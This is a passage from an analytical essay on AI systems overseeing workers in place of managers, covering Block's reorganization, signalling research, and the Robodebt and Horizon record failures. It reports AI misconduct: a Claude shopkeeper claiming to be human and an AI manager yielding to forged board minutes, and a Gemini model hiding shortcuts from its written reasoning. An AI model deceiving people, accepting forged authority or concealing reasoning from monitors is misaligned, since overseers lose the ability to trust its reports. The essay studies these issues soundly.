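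In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal, much like a cover letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the job post and addressed its details. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same worker, it got no credit for being tailored. For most workers, the platform's logs also showed how much time passed between opening the job post and applying.

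| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5, or 11.9 with the platform's AI writing tool |
| Price cut that improved a worker's chances as much as a clearly better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Did more time spent go with a higher score? | Yes | Yes without the tool, but with it the score fell |
| Did a higher score predict a five-star result? | Yes | No |

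A "clearly better" proposal here is one that scores one standard deviation above another. Before ChatGPT, employers were right to pay attention to proposals, because workers who spent longer on them were also more likely to finish the job well. Time spent still predicted a good result in 2024, but employers can't see how long an applicant took, and they could no longer infer it from the proposal. Scores varied more than before, but employers could learn little from the differences.

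To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more and no longer had a proposal to justify the price. Employers were about as well off as before, since they hired less able workers but paid them less.

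These hiring figures are for a hypothetical market in which proposals reveal nothing. In the real market, employers in 2024 still gave a better proposal more than half its old weight. The comparison of real applications is also before-and-after, so other changes in freelance coding during those years could have affected it. But scores rose sharply when the platform introduced its writing tool in April 2023, and that rise is hard to explain without the tool.

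An office has protections that Freelancer.com lacks. Ruth's colleagues have seen her work, whereas over 99.9 percent of those applications came from people who had never worked for the employer. An AI overseer that can judge her only from text is closer to an employer reading proposals from strangers. Tests of AI judges suggest it also tends to favor model-written prose.

Galdin and Silbert make a distinction that applies well to status updates. When writing takes little effort, it loses its value as a signal if people are writing to persuade, but the information can improve if they are writing to inform. Suppose Ruth hates writing and an assistant turns her rough notes into a clear summary for the billing team. Both sides gain, and she has no reason to exaggerate. If the same summary also feeds her December rating, she has a reason to exaggerate, and the billing team may get a less useful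 document.

Losing effort as a signal matters less when somebody can check the result. A manager who can see that the code works doesn't need to know how long it took to write. Effort was most useful as evidence in work such as a risk assessment, where the reader relies on the writer having thought about the risks and may not find out for years whether she did.

### What people are willing to hide

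*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examines how people use AI to manage what others can tell about their work. It analyses 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had collected from 1,000 people in a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. An AI system conducted each interview, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

They looked for five things that AI use can obscure. Two concern who is behind a piece of work: whether it expresses the sender's own voice, and whether the sender can explain and defend it. The other three concern what the person did: whether they were unsure, whether they were paying attention, and how much effort they put in. People allowed AI to obscure voice or responsibility 464 times and resisted 344 times, but allowed it to obscure uncertainty, attention or effort 822 times and resisted only 50 times.

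One software developer said he and the other developers share their AI tools openly with each other but hide them from management. He finished a task in 16 minutes, didn't tell his employer, and took the rest of the day off to extend his weekend. This is a small example of the ratchet effect, since a manager who knew about the 16 minutes would probably expect the next task just as fast. The work was real, and an AI overseer judging the result would have rated it correctly, but the result wouldn't have shown how quickly the team could now work.

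A nursery teacher gave an AI system samples of her old notes on children so that it could write new ones for their parents in her style. She now worries that people would notice the drop in quality if she wrote one herself. Another worker removes filler from AI-written reports, swaps in words he would naturally use, and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake so that colleagues know he is human. A project lead described people skipping calls because an AI system would take notes. The notes left out some tasks assigned on the call and included others that no one had assigned. When fewer people attend, fewer can correct these errors.

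Van Nuenen and colleagues think people guard their voice more than their effort partly because readers can recognize AI prose. Coworkers notice its dashes and stock phrases, and detection software looks for them too, but neither can detect how many hours the writer saved. Offices also judge people mainly by what they deliver, so saving effort feels like efficiency and needs no excuse.

The counts overstate how much deliberate hiding the interviews contain. In most cases, a person described something that *could* obscure their work without saying that it did. Only 11 percent of the cases about uncertainty were explicit. Someone who asks a chatbot for help when stuck could count as hiding uncertainty, though few people would say the same of someone who looked up the answer in a book.

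GPT-5.4 did most of the sorting. Two people who checked 50 of the interviews largely agreed with its sorting, but they often disagreed about whether workers could vouch for what they had produced. The participants came from sites that recruit people for paid online tasks. They described their own behaviour, and nobody observed what their colleagues noticed. The study is good evidence that people do these things and think about them in the ways it describes, but weak evidence of how common this behaviour is in a typical office.

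For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 office professionals in the winter of 2024–25 and found that they saw removing the signs of AI use as proof of their expertise. Hiding their AI use also gave colleagues fewer chances to learn from them. Lütke's rule that Shopify's agent must work in open channels addresses this for that agent, but it can't cover a chatbot on somebody's phone.

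### Keeping the criteria secret

If people shape their work to fit the measure, an organization might try keeping the measure secret. Hospitals could game the star ratings partly because they knew exactly what would count and when, so Bevan and Hood recommend some uncertainty about what inspectors will examine.

Hatim Rahman studied a stronger version of this idea at the freelance marketplace, mentioned earlier, that replaced its star ratings with a secret score. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, documents and his own observations as a registered user. The platform had trouble with gaming, and so many freelancers had excellent ratings that clients could hardly tell them apart. The new scores did distinguish between freelancers.

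Freelancers kept reacting to the score even though they couldn't see how it worked. Some changed the kinds of jobs they took or how they handled contracts, then watched whether their score changed. Others became cautious and did less on the platform, for example by avoiding clients they didn't know. Their responses depended on how well they were doing, how much they relied on the platform for income, and whether their score had recently dropped.

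So secrecy made both gaming and honest improvement harder. A freelancer who would gladly have fixed a real fault had no way to find it. Rahman's interviews can't show whether clients got better work overall, which the platform would need to know to judge whether the secrecy was worthwhile. The freelancers could also leave the platform or use it less. An employee can't easily do the same with her employer's AI overseer, so she might react more by guessing how it scores work.

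Guessing what earns a high score may be easier with a language model than with a private formula. If Ruth suspects that her company uses a popular commercial model, she can paste in her own updates, ask the same model to rate them as a strict manager would, and revise them until the score goes up. Twenty attempts might take her half an hour. She wouldn't see the company's instructions to the model, but she could learn what the model generally rates highly. Colleagues who didn't think of this, or who thought it dishonest, would be at a disadvantage.

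An employer could tell staff that it values careful code, clear documents and help to colleagues, without saying which weeks or projects it will examine closely. Staff would then know how to improve, and would gain less from polishing one part of the record. Schools do something similar when they publish a syllabus but not the exam questions, which gives pupils a reason to study every topic.

Keeping the rating formula secret works only for things the employer can examine. Pupils ignore a topic they know can never appear in the exam, and Ruth knows without seeing the formula that an overseer reading text will miss her conversations in the corridor. Secrecy may stop her from splitting her tickets, but it gives her no reason to talk to the billing team.

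## What can go wrong when AI systems replace managers

So far, Ruth has had a manager who might notice some of what the AI overseer misses. Block, the American payments company behind Cash App and Square, plans to do without most of its managers and have an AI system pass along the information they used to.

### Block's plan

Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, and Roelof Botha, a Block board member and partner at the investment firm Sequoia, published the plan in March 2026 as an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They trace the organization chart back to the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Each officer collected information from below and passed orders down. One person can lead only three to eight others effectively, so a large organization needs many layers, and every layer slows information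 down. Dorsey and Botha argue that companies kept this structure because nothing else could carry information between thousands of people.

They think AI can now replace managers. Block's staff mostly work remotely, so their discussions, code, plans and problems already leave a record. An AI system would use this record to maintain a *company world model*, a running account of what people are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going. Anyone at Block could ask it questions. A second model would describe customers based on their payments.

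Three roles would remain, with no permanent middle management. Individual contributors would build and operate things. "Directly responsible individuals" would each take on a problem, such as shops leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days and could draw people from other teams. Player-coaches would train their colleagues while doing the same kind of work.

Dorsey went further in a podcast interview, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*. He said that at most five people stood between him and any employee, that he wanted to cut this to two or three within the year, and that ideally all 6,000 employees would report to him. He asked listeners to imagine a company that was "entirely legible". He treats this as a goal and doesn't mention Scott.

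The plan addresses a real problem, which is that information is lost as it passes up through managers. If each person passes on 80 percent of what matters (an invented figure), about 33 percent reaches the top after five people, compared with 64 percent after two. Managers also leave things out on purpose. Botha complains of people jockeying for position, and of products that win approval because somebody argued forcefully for them.

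Dorsey and Botha concede that people sense things the model can't, including trust, cultural context and "the feeling in a room". They want people to make ethical decisions and decisions that could ruin the company. They also expect parts of the plan to break before working. In the interview, both denied that AI would make most of the decisions.

They don't explain how something one person senses would reach anyone else. Suppose an engineer comes away from a call thinking that a partner firm no longer trusts Block. She can act on that within her own job. If she writes it down, the system can pass it on, but she may not want to put something based only on a feeling in a searchable record. In the past, she might have mentioned it to her manager, who would have mentioned it to someone senior. The plan keeps the people who notice such things but removes their usual way of telling others. In the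 interview, Botha also described the system as "just ground truth", which is hard to reconcile with the concession in the essay.

### The job cuts and what followed

On 26 February 2026, a month before the essay, Block announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better, and he predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Block's shares rose nearly 18 percent the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

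Dorsey says the process took less than three weeks. His team asked how few people Block needed to keep its services running, satisfy regulators, and keep growing while it rebuilt itself. They added a margin for mistakes, and they did make some. Miller (2026), in *Rehiring Amid Workforce Reductions*, reports that at least four people had returned by mid-March, including a design engineer whom Block had laid off by accident. Some came back largely because colleagues pushed for their return.

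Dorsey expects to be more confident about such decisions when more of the company is legible. That makes sense if the information was in the record and nobody had time to read it. But if the colleagues knew something no one had written down, a better reader of the record would have made the same mistake.

Block's results since then are mostly good. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May, reports that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many code changes in mid-April as in January, and that the rate of incidents after a change was more than 70 percent lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. The first figure is per engineer, so the total number of changes rose by less. If 40 percent of the engineers left, for example, the total rose by half (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5). The second figure covers a quarter that was almost two-thirds over when Block announced the cuts, so most of the improvement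 can't have come from the new structure. Block partly credits a wider effort on reliability.

*Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey said in August that Block was shipping products faster and that other businesses could copy the strategy. Gross profit in the third quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 24 percent growth before the cuts. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that adjusted operating income rose 92 percent, almost entirely because of Cash App's lending. Losing two-fifths of its staff did not speed up Block's growth, but it did little visible harm, which counts against predictions of a quick collapse. But Block is still earning money from products and relationships that the larger company built, so the harm may appear later, as it did with the German spruce.

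On 4 November, Block cut more jobs, telling some staff in customer operations, risk operations and training content that their roles were ending. It did not disclose how many. The fullest account, Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, relays reporting by Business Insider. In February, Dorsey had defended making one large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. In the November notice, the company mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI specifically.

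It isn't clear how much any of this had to do with AI. Tech Brew (2026) notes that Block tripled its headcount between 2019 and 2022, and that some people saw the February cuts as a correction for that hiring, with AI as the new explanation. Constantz and Mason (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing*, describe the same debate. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told Fortune that she didn't think the cuts were about bloat. Block also has a product to promote, since it has begun selling its internal AI tools to other companies under the name Builderlab, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026).

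None of these figures measures whether the company world model describes Block accurately. To find out, someone would have to compare the model with what people at Block know from other sources.

### Losing the second source

A manager reads the same tickets and updates as an AI overseer, but she also talks to people, sits in on calls and notices who has gone quiet. When what she sees and hears conflicts with the written record, she has a reason to look into it, which is how an organization usually discovers that its records are wrong.

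Suppose a company has 200 projects, and 20 of them are in trouble despite positive status updates. An AI overseer finds 10 of the 20, perhaps because code changes have nearly stopped. Managers find 12 by talking to their teams. Six projects are on both lists, so together they find 16 and miss four. If the company removes the managers, it misses 10.

It also loses any idea of how many it is missing. With two lists, the company can estimate the total in the way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake:

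troubled projects ≈ found by overseer × found by managers ÷ found by both = 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20

The overseer caught six of the 12 troubled projects that managers reported, which suggests that it catches about half of all troubled projects. It caught 10 in total, so there are probably about 20. With only the overseer's list, an executive sees 10 troubled projects and can't tell whether that is 10 out of 10 or 10 out of 40. She may even think things have improved, because she now hears about 10 troubled projects instead of 16.

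The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent. If some projects are hard for everyone to see into, both lists will omit them and the estimate will be too low. Many managers only read the dashboard and add nothing, so a company would lose little by dismissing them. A better overseer that found 16 projects by itself would match the pair, but the company would have no way to know it had one.

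Block's plan keeps some people who could act as a second source of information. A player-coach who works beside an engineer will see much that never gets into a ticket. Whether this helps depends on whether she has someone to tell when she thinks the model is wrong, and whether that person trusts her account over the system's output.

### How decisions make the record look right

An error in the record can get worse once people act on it. Suppose Ruth works at a company with no managers, and the AI overseer's record shows that she closes few tickets, so the company lets her go. The following spring, the billing team starts rebuilding something the accounts team has already finished, and with Ruth gone, nobody stops it. The billing team closes 30 tickets over six weeks. These appear in the record as completed work, so the company seems to have become more productive since Ruth left.

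The new hires take longer to learn. The overseer can see that their code fails more often, but it can't connect this to Ruth because nobody wrote down that she was helping them. It might recommend hiring more experienced people, which could work but would mean paying higher salaries.

The following year, the overseer compares staff with those who did well before, who are now mostly people like Dana. The company never learns how Ruth would have done if she had stayed. A bank has the same problem when it judges its lending rules only by the customers it accepted, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

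Something from outside has to break this cycle. Dorsey and Botha suggest using customers' payments, which they call "the most honest signal in the world". They are right that money is harder to fake than a status update. If Block's products get worse, customers will eventually spend less, regardless of what the staff have written.

But payment data reveals very little about why revenue changes or why customers act as they do. Revenue may fall two years after the company loses the people who kept its teams coordinated, and by then there will be many other possible explanations. Customers' behaviour is also partly a response to Block's own suggestions. In the May filing, Block says system prompts start about 70 percent of conversations with its two AI assistants for customers. Dorsey and Botha describe a system that offers a restaurant a short-term loan before the owner thinks of looking for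 one. If she accepts, the payment data shows that she borrowed, but not whether she needed to. A system that treats each acceptance as evidence of demand will offer more loans.

### Knowledge that is spread among many people

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made the classic argument against running an economy from one place. He wrote that much useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling vessels that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought no central planner could use this knowledge, because planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

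That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economize on it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

A language model can read prose without first sorting it into categories, which weakens the part of this argument about statistics but affects the rest less. Ruth realized that the two teams' plans clashed only when she overheard a conversation, so no one could have collected that fact from her in January. Her realization was useful because she acted on it within minutes.

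Dorsey and Botha partly agree with Hayek, because they want people at the edge of the company to decide for themselves. Botha compares the plan to a market, in which the company learns from signals what to build. Inside a firm, though, the billing team can't learn from a price that the accounts team has already done the work. Someone who buys tin at the wrong price loses her own money, so she has a reason to be careful. An employee who writes a cheerful status update about a failing project usually loses nothing, at least for a while.

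### Scott's four conditions

Each of the four conditions that Scott thought must combine to cause disaster has a rough equivalent in a company and in a public agency:

| Condition | Company run from an AI overseer | Agency that pays benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying order | The model stands in for the work | The file stands in for the claimant's life |
| Excessive confidence | Executives call the model "ground truth" | Officials treat a mismatch in the data as proof |
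| Power to impose the plan | The company can reorganize or dismiss staff | The law lets the agency demand money back |
| No capacity to resist | Staff have no union and few other job offers | Claimants can't use another agency and rarely have a lawyer |

Australia's Robodebt scheme met all four for several years, without any AI. The government wanted to find people who had earned money while claiming benefits. Tax records showed yearly income, but entitlement depended on fortnightly income, so a computer program divided the yearly figure by 26. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits honestly. The program would assume that she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she had no income, and she would receive a demand for repayment.

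Before Robodebt, officials checked suspected debts with employers, who were a second source. Under the new scheme, claimants had to disprove the debts, sometimes with years-old payslips. The scheme ended in late 2019, after people who had received demands sued the government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "neither fair nor legal".

A company has as much power over its internal structure as most governments have over anything. Block, for example, decided to remove two-fifths of its staff in under three weeks. The fourth condition fits a company less well, because an engineer whom the overseer undervalues can leave and work for a competitor. If the overseer undervalues many such people, the competitor gets good staff cheaply and the first company falls behind. Scott also saw large corporations as simplifiers, but he noted that "for capitalists, simplification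 must pay." A state can use tax money to keep a bad scheme going for decades, but a company that loses money every year will eventually run out.

These protections work best when employers differ from each other, and many are moving toward having fewer managers. Munis (2026), in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs partly to remove layers, and that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has replaced managers with "player-coaches", according to Fortune. If these companies also bought similar AI systems, Ruth could leave one employer and find that the next undervalued her for the same reason. Wasteful employers would still lose ground to competitors, but none would gain an advantage by seeing what she does.

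People also have to know what they are resisting. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning sorts people as a bureaucracy does and adjusts itself as a market does, but through feedback that those people mostly can't see. French peasants knew that the tax depended on their windows. When an official category is public, the people it treats badly can find each other and complain together. But an algorithm may put somebody in a group that has no name and changes every week. If an AI overseer gives low marks to staff who write tersely, they may never learn that they have this in common.

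Farrell and Fourcade also warn that such systems can make heavily managed results look like what people freely say they want. Dorsey said in the interview that, ideally, customers would make most of Block's decisions through what they ask its systems to do. That would give customers more influence than a survey does, but Block would still choose what the system suggests to them and which of their requests to build.

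### AI systems in charge of a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* provides some evidence of what happens when an AI system manages a business and depends on what people tell it. Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The system, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message.

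An AI that ran a shop at Anthropic lost money in the first phase of the experiment. Anthropic reports that staff talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The second phase used better models and tools. The shop became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though customers could still manipulate the AI.

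Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash to impose financial discipline, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two systems also spent nights exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. The manager added a layer of oversight but little independent information, because both systems were versions of Claude and worked from text.

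The clearest case of an AI manager accepting a false record comes from a similar shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, described in Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025). One reporter forged a document stating that the business existed to bring joy to the Journal's staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the authority of Seymour Cash, the AI manager, and stopped all selling for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who questioned it at first and then gave in, and everything in the shop became free.

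A human manager could also be fooled by forged minutes, but she would probably remember whether she had been at the meeting, or call someone who would have been there. The two AI systems had only the messages and the document to go on.

These experiments are weak evidence about companies today. The customers were trying to trick the systems, much of the point was entertainment, and the models are several generations old. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but they would still need something to compare a plausible forgery with.

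### When most of the staff are AI agents

Much of the trouble described so far comes from work that people do without writing it down. An organization staffed largely by AI agents would have much less unwritten work, because agents do nearly all their work in text. Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026) reports that Ahuja expects agents to appear on organization charts. In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace where agents join as members alongside people. PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that Buzz logs every action under the agent's own identity.

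In the coverage formula, the share of work that leaves text and the share that an overseer could open would both be close to 100 percent. If one agent stops another from repeating a finished project, a log will record it. The company could even rerun the same agents without a particular document to see whether that document had changed their decision, which nobody can do with Ruth and the billing team.

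Even a complete record of what AI agents wrote does not fully show why they acted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Afterward, the model disclosed far fewer shortcuts but hid a larger share of those it took. A company that rewards its agents for tidy logs may therefore get tidier logs without better conduct, as it might with people.

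Agents' text can also be internally consistent but wrong about the world. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods on behalf of staff. One advertised 19 ping-pong balls, and another offered three dollars for them. The whole negotiation is on record, but someone still has to count the balls to check that there are 19.

An AI overseer that relies on written records can mistake copies of an error for independent confirmation. Suppose a document gives the wrong end date for a contract, and 50 agents copy the date into their own notes. An overseer that searches for the date will find 51 documents that agree, though 50 of them copied it from the first. People copy errors too, but a group of 50 people is more likely to include someone who was in the room when the contract was signed. An overseer could trace each note back to its source, and good logs would make that easier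 than it is with human staff. Tracing would show that all the notes came from one document, but not that the date in that document was wrong.

Agents may also make a system less flexible. An agent could learn to make exceptions, as the line leaders in Bernstein's factory did, but its owner would have to trust it with that discretion, and companies that want predictable agents may not want to.

### Gradual disempowerment

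*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends a similar worry from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. People can use that dependence by voting, striking or quitting, and officials can refuse an order or quietly soften a bad rule.

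If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will have less reason to care whether people are content. Each step may be reasonable for the company or state taking it, because keeping slower and costlier humans risks falling behind competitors that don't. The changes can also reinforce each other. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that raises most of its revenue from such companies depends less on what voters earn. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose most of their influence this way without any AI system trying to seize power, and that the loss might be irreversible.

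Removing managers is a small part of such a process, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Middle managers learn things that executives would rather not hear, and executives have to listen because the company can't run without managers. Once AI systems can do the managers' work, executives can ignore them.

One reply is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid of upsetting them. People who still had votes and property could use AI systems to read laws, watch officials and argue on their behalf, and many would be better represented than they are now. Kulveit and colleagues list such AI delegates as a possible remedy. Companies would also still need customers.

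The reply shows that the loss of influence isn't inevitable, but the comparison with pensioners is only partly reassuring. Pensioners live among working people who are related to them and expect to retire one day, and no society has tried giving everyone a vote when hardly anyone's labour is needed. The argument for disempowerment is just as untested. The pressures it describes plausibly exist, but it gives no good way to estimate their strength relative to laws, elections and competition.

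AI delegates would also have to be reliable, and their clients would need a way to check that they were. A voter who learned about her government only from her delegate would be like the executive with a list of 10 troubled projects, who couldn't know whether the list was complete without hearing from somebody else.

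## Ways to check the record against the work

Between 1999 and early 2002, the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in all its branches. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the postmaster responsible for the difference.

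The Post Office's Horizon accounting system had bugs that sometimes produced shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew this before the installation began, and that postmasters complained almost as soon as the system was installed. The Post Office went on insisting that the data was accurate. The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation. The families of 13 people who killed themselves say that false shortfalls drove their relatives to suicide. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, did not have the medical evidence to make a finding on this, but he considers it a real possibility.

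The Horizon software did not use AI. An AI overseer would make different mistakes, but a company could respond the same way, by trusting the record and suspecting whoever disputes it.

About 555 claimants had to sue the Post Office to establish that Horizon was unreliable, which the High Court found in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The Post Office's own *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* lists several checks that were missing. A postmaster could not record in Horizon that she disputed a figure. She had to ring a helpline, and the figure stayed in the system. She could look up her branch's transactions for only 42 days, later extended to 60. Only the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the record of which keys her staff had pressed. Fujitsu could also change a branch's accounts without telling the postmaster, and it kept no proper log of the changes. It probably used its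 remote access about once a day over the life of the system.

The Post Office also failed to track its own errors. When its figures disagreed with a client's, such as a bank's, it could send the branch a correction, which the postmaster could challenge. It kept no overall count of how many challenges succeeded. An expert for the claimants calculated that 23 percent of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander were wrong. The Post Office's expert thought this showed the process was working well, but the judge disagreed.

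The Post Office's expert also counted postmasters' scrutiny of their own accounts among Horizon's main protections against error. The judge called this illogical. A postmaster might notice that something was wrong, but she couldn't see the evidence that would show why, and the Post Office didn't believe her.

The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. In July 2026, Williams said the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026).

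A company could cheaply provide most of these missing checks by letting staff mark an entry as disputed, showing them the messages behind it, logging every change and counting how many disputes staff win. These measures catch errors that somebody notices and contests. To find work like Ruth's, which was never recorded, the company needs a source outside the record.

### Sending managers to look

A manager who spends a morning with the billing team can see things that leave no written record. The best evidence on such visits comes from American hospitals, where they are a popular way to improve safety. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) reports a randomized trial of them.

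Researchers recruited 92 hospitals at random, then randomly chose 24 of them to run an 18-month programme. In each round, which took about three months, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, visited the same ward or department for 30 minutes to two hours, each watching a different person or process. The managers also held an open meeting with staff about safety, chose which problems to tackle, and were encouraged to report back on what they had done.

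Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. In the 56 departments with visits, the average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69, while in 138 similar departments at other hospitals it stayed at 3.8. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and departments, Tucker and Singer estimate that the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points.

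Results varied widely between departments. The programme worked better where more of the problems staff solved were easy. At one hospital, for example, staff had been keeping protective equipment on patients' bed tables, and managers bought carts for it. Concentrating on the most dangerous problems brought no detectable benefit. The programme also worked better where a senior manager was personally responsible for getting more of the problems fixed. Tucker and Singer conclude that visits helped only when they led to action.

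The explanation is less certain than the average effect, because departments weren't randomly assigned which problems to choose. The finding about easy problems rests on 24 departments in eight hospitals. A 27-percentage-point increase in the share of easy problems went with a rise of about 0.27 points in the nurses' ratings. (The paper's text gives a full point, which doesn't match its regression.) The outcome was also nurses' opinions, because hospitals refused to share data on safety incidents. Nurses who have just been asked to list dangers may notice more of them and rate their department lower, even if patients are no worse off.

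An earlier trial by Thomas, Sexton and colleagues was less discouraging. Executives visited units of a teaching hospital three times, four weeks apart. According to Tucker and Singer, the visits improved opinions of safety only among staff who had taken part in one.

The programme succeeded in finding problems. Staff and managers identified 1,245 safety problems, about 19 per department, but acted on only about 11 of those 19. An AI overseer could produce a list of 19 problems overnight, and then another. Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals* recommends acting on known problems and building the capacity to solve more, instead of collecting reports that nobody can act on, and this advice would apply to AI oversight too.

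A visitor may also see only the official version of the work, as the managers in Bernstein's factory did, and that version is already in the record. A manager who spends a month with a team and does some of its work would probably see more than one who visits for an hour.

### Random audits and questions to colleagues

A company can check a sample of the AI overseer's pages, since it can't watch everyone. Suppose it has 4,000 staff and picks 60 pages at random. For each page, an auditor interviews the employee and two colleagues about a recent fortnight, and reads the page only afterwards so that it doesn't shape the questions. At four hours a page, including the interviewees' time, the audit takes 240 hours.

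If the auditors find a serious omission on 15 of the 60 pages, the company can estimate that about 25 percent of all its pages have one, give or take roughly 11 percentage points. If they find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent (a rule of thumb sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size).

The audit sample has to be random and include people with good ratings. A company that audits only the people who complain will miss those who don't know what their record leaves out, and those whose record overstates their work, because people rarely complain about errors in their favour.

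Audits can recover work that left no text, as well as text that the search or the summary dropped. They depend on people's memories, so an auditor should ask about recent, specific events. In the English hospitals, outside auditors found the altered waiting lists, which is evidence that such checks catch problems that don't show in the figures. But those auditors were checking records for false entries, and work that has no entry at all is harder to find.

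Asking colleagues whom they rely on targets Ruth's kind of work more directly. Once a quarter, the company could ask everyone to name up to three people who helped them do their work better, with an example for each. At five minutes each, 4,000 people would spend about 333 hours on it. The new hire would probably name Ruth, and someone in billing might too.

The answers would soon become less useful if pay depended directly on the number of mentions, because friends could agree to name each other. People who do necessary but unwelcome work, such as refusing unsafe requests, might also get few mentions. The company would do better to use the answers to decide where to look, for example by finding out why nine people named an engineer whose page is nearly empty.

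Comparing a team's results before and after someone joins could reveal help that neither the helper nor their colleagues would think to mention. This takes little extra work where an employer already tracks results, but few offices have enough comparable teams.

### Letting a manager overrule the rating

Many firms let managers adjust pay for contributions that the firm's measures miss. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, worked out when this helps and when it fails.

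Their model begins with a flawed measure. A worker's effort raises both her real contribution and the measure, but on some days it affects one much more than the other. Let μ be the effect of her effort on the measure relative to its effect on her contribution, with an average of 1. On the Tuesday when Ruth stopped the duplicated rebuild, μ was close to 0. On a day when she fixes something trivial that generates four tickets, it is well above 1. She knows which kind of day it is before she decides how hard to work, but the firm doesn't. If the firm can reward only the measure, the best reward is:

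best reward = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of μ)

The best reward for a perfect measure would be 1. If μ is 2 on half of Ruth's days and 0 on the other half, its variance is 1, and the best reward is one half. A stronger reward would make her work too hard on the days that count double, and the money would still give her no reason to work on the days that don't count. So a firm with a poor measure should tie less pay to it, even if the measure is right on average.

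Judgement can fill the gap if the manager sees what Ruth actually contributed. The difficulty is that no court can enforce a promise to reward "helpfulness". After Ruth has helped, the firm could save money by claiming that she hadn't. A firm that cares only about profit will keep its promise as long as the bonus costs less than the loss of her trust:

largest believable bonus = (yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without it) ÷ interest rate

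Suppose, with invented figures, that trust is worth $2,000 a year per employee to the firm and the interest rate is 10 percent. The firm can then credibly promise a bonus of up to $20,000. If it buys a better AI overseer that adds $1,500 to what it could earn by paying on the record alone, without changing what it earns with trust, then trust is worth only $500 a year and the largest believable bonus falls to $5,000. In the model, a good enough measure can make any such promise worthless even if it is still imperfect, because the firm would no longer lose much by breaking its word.

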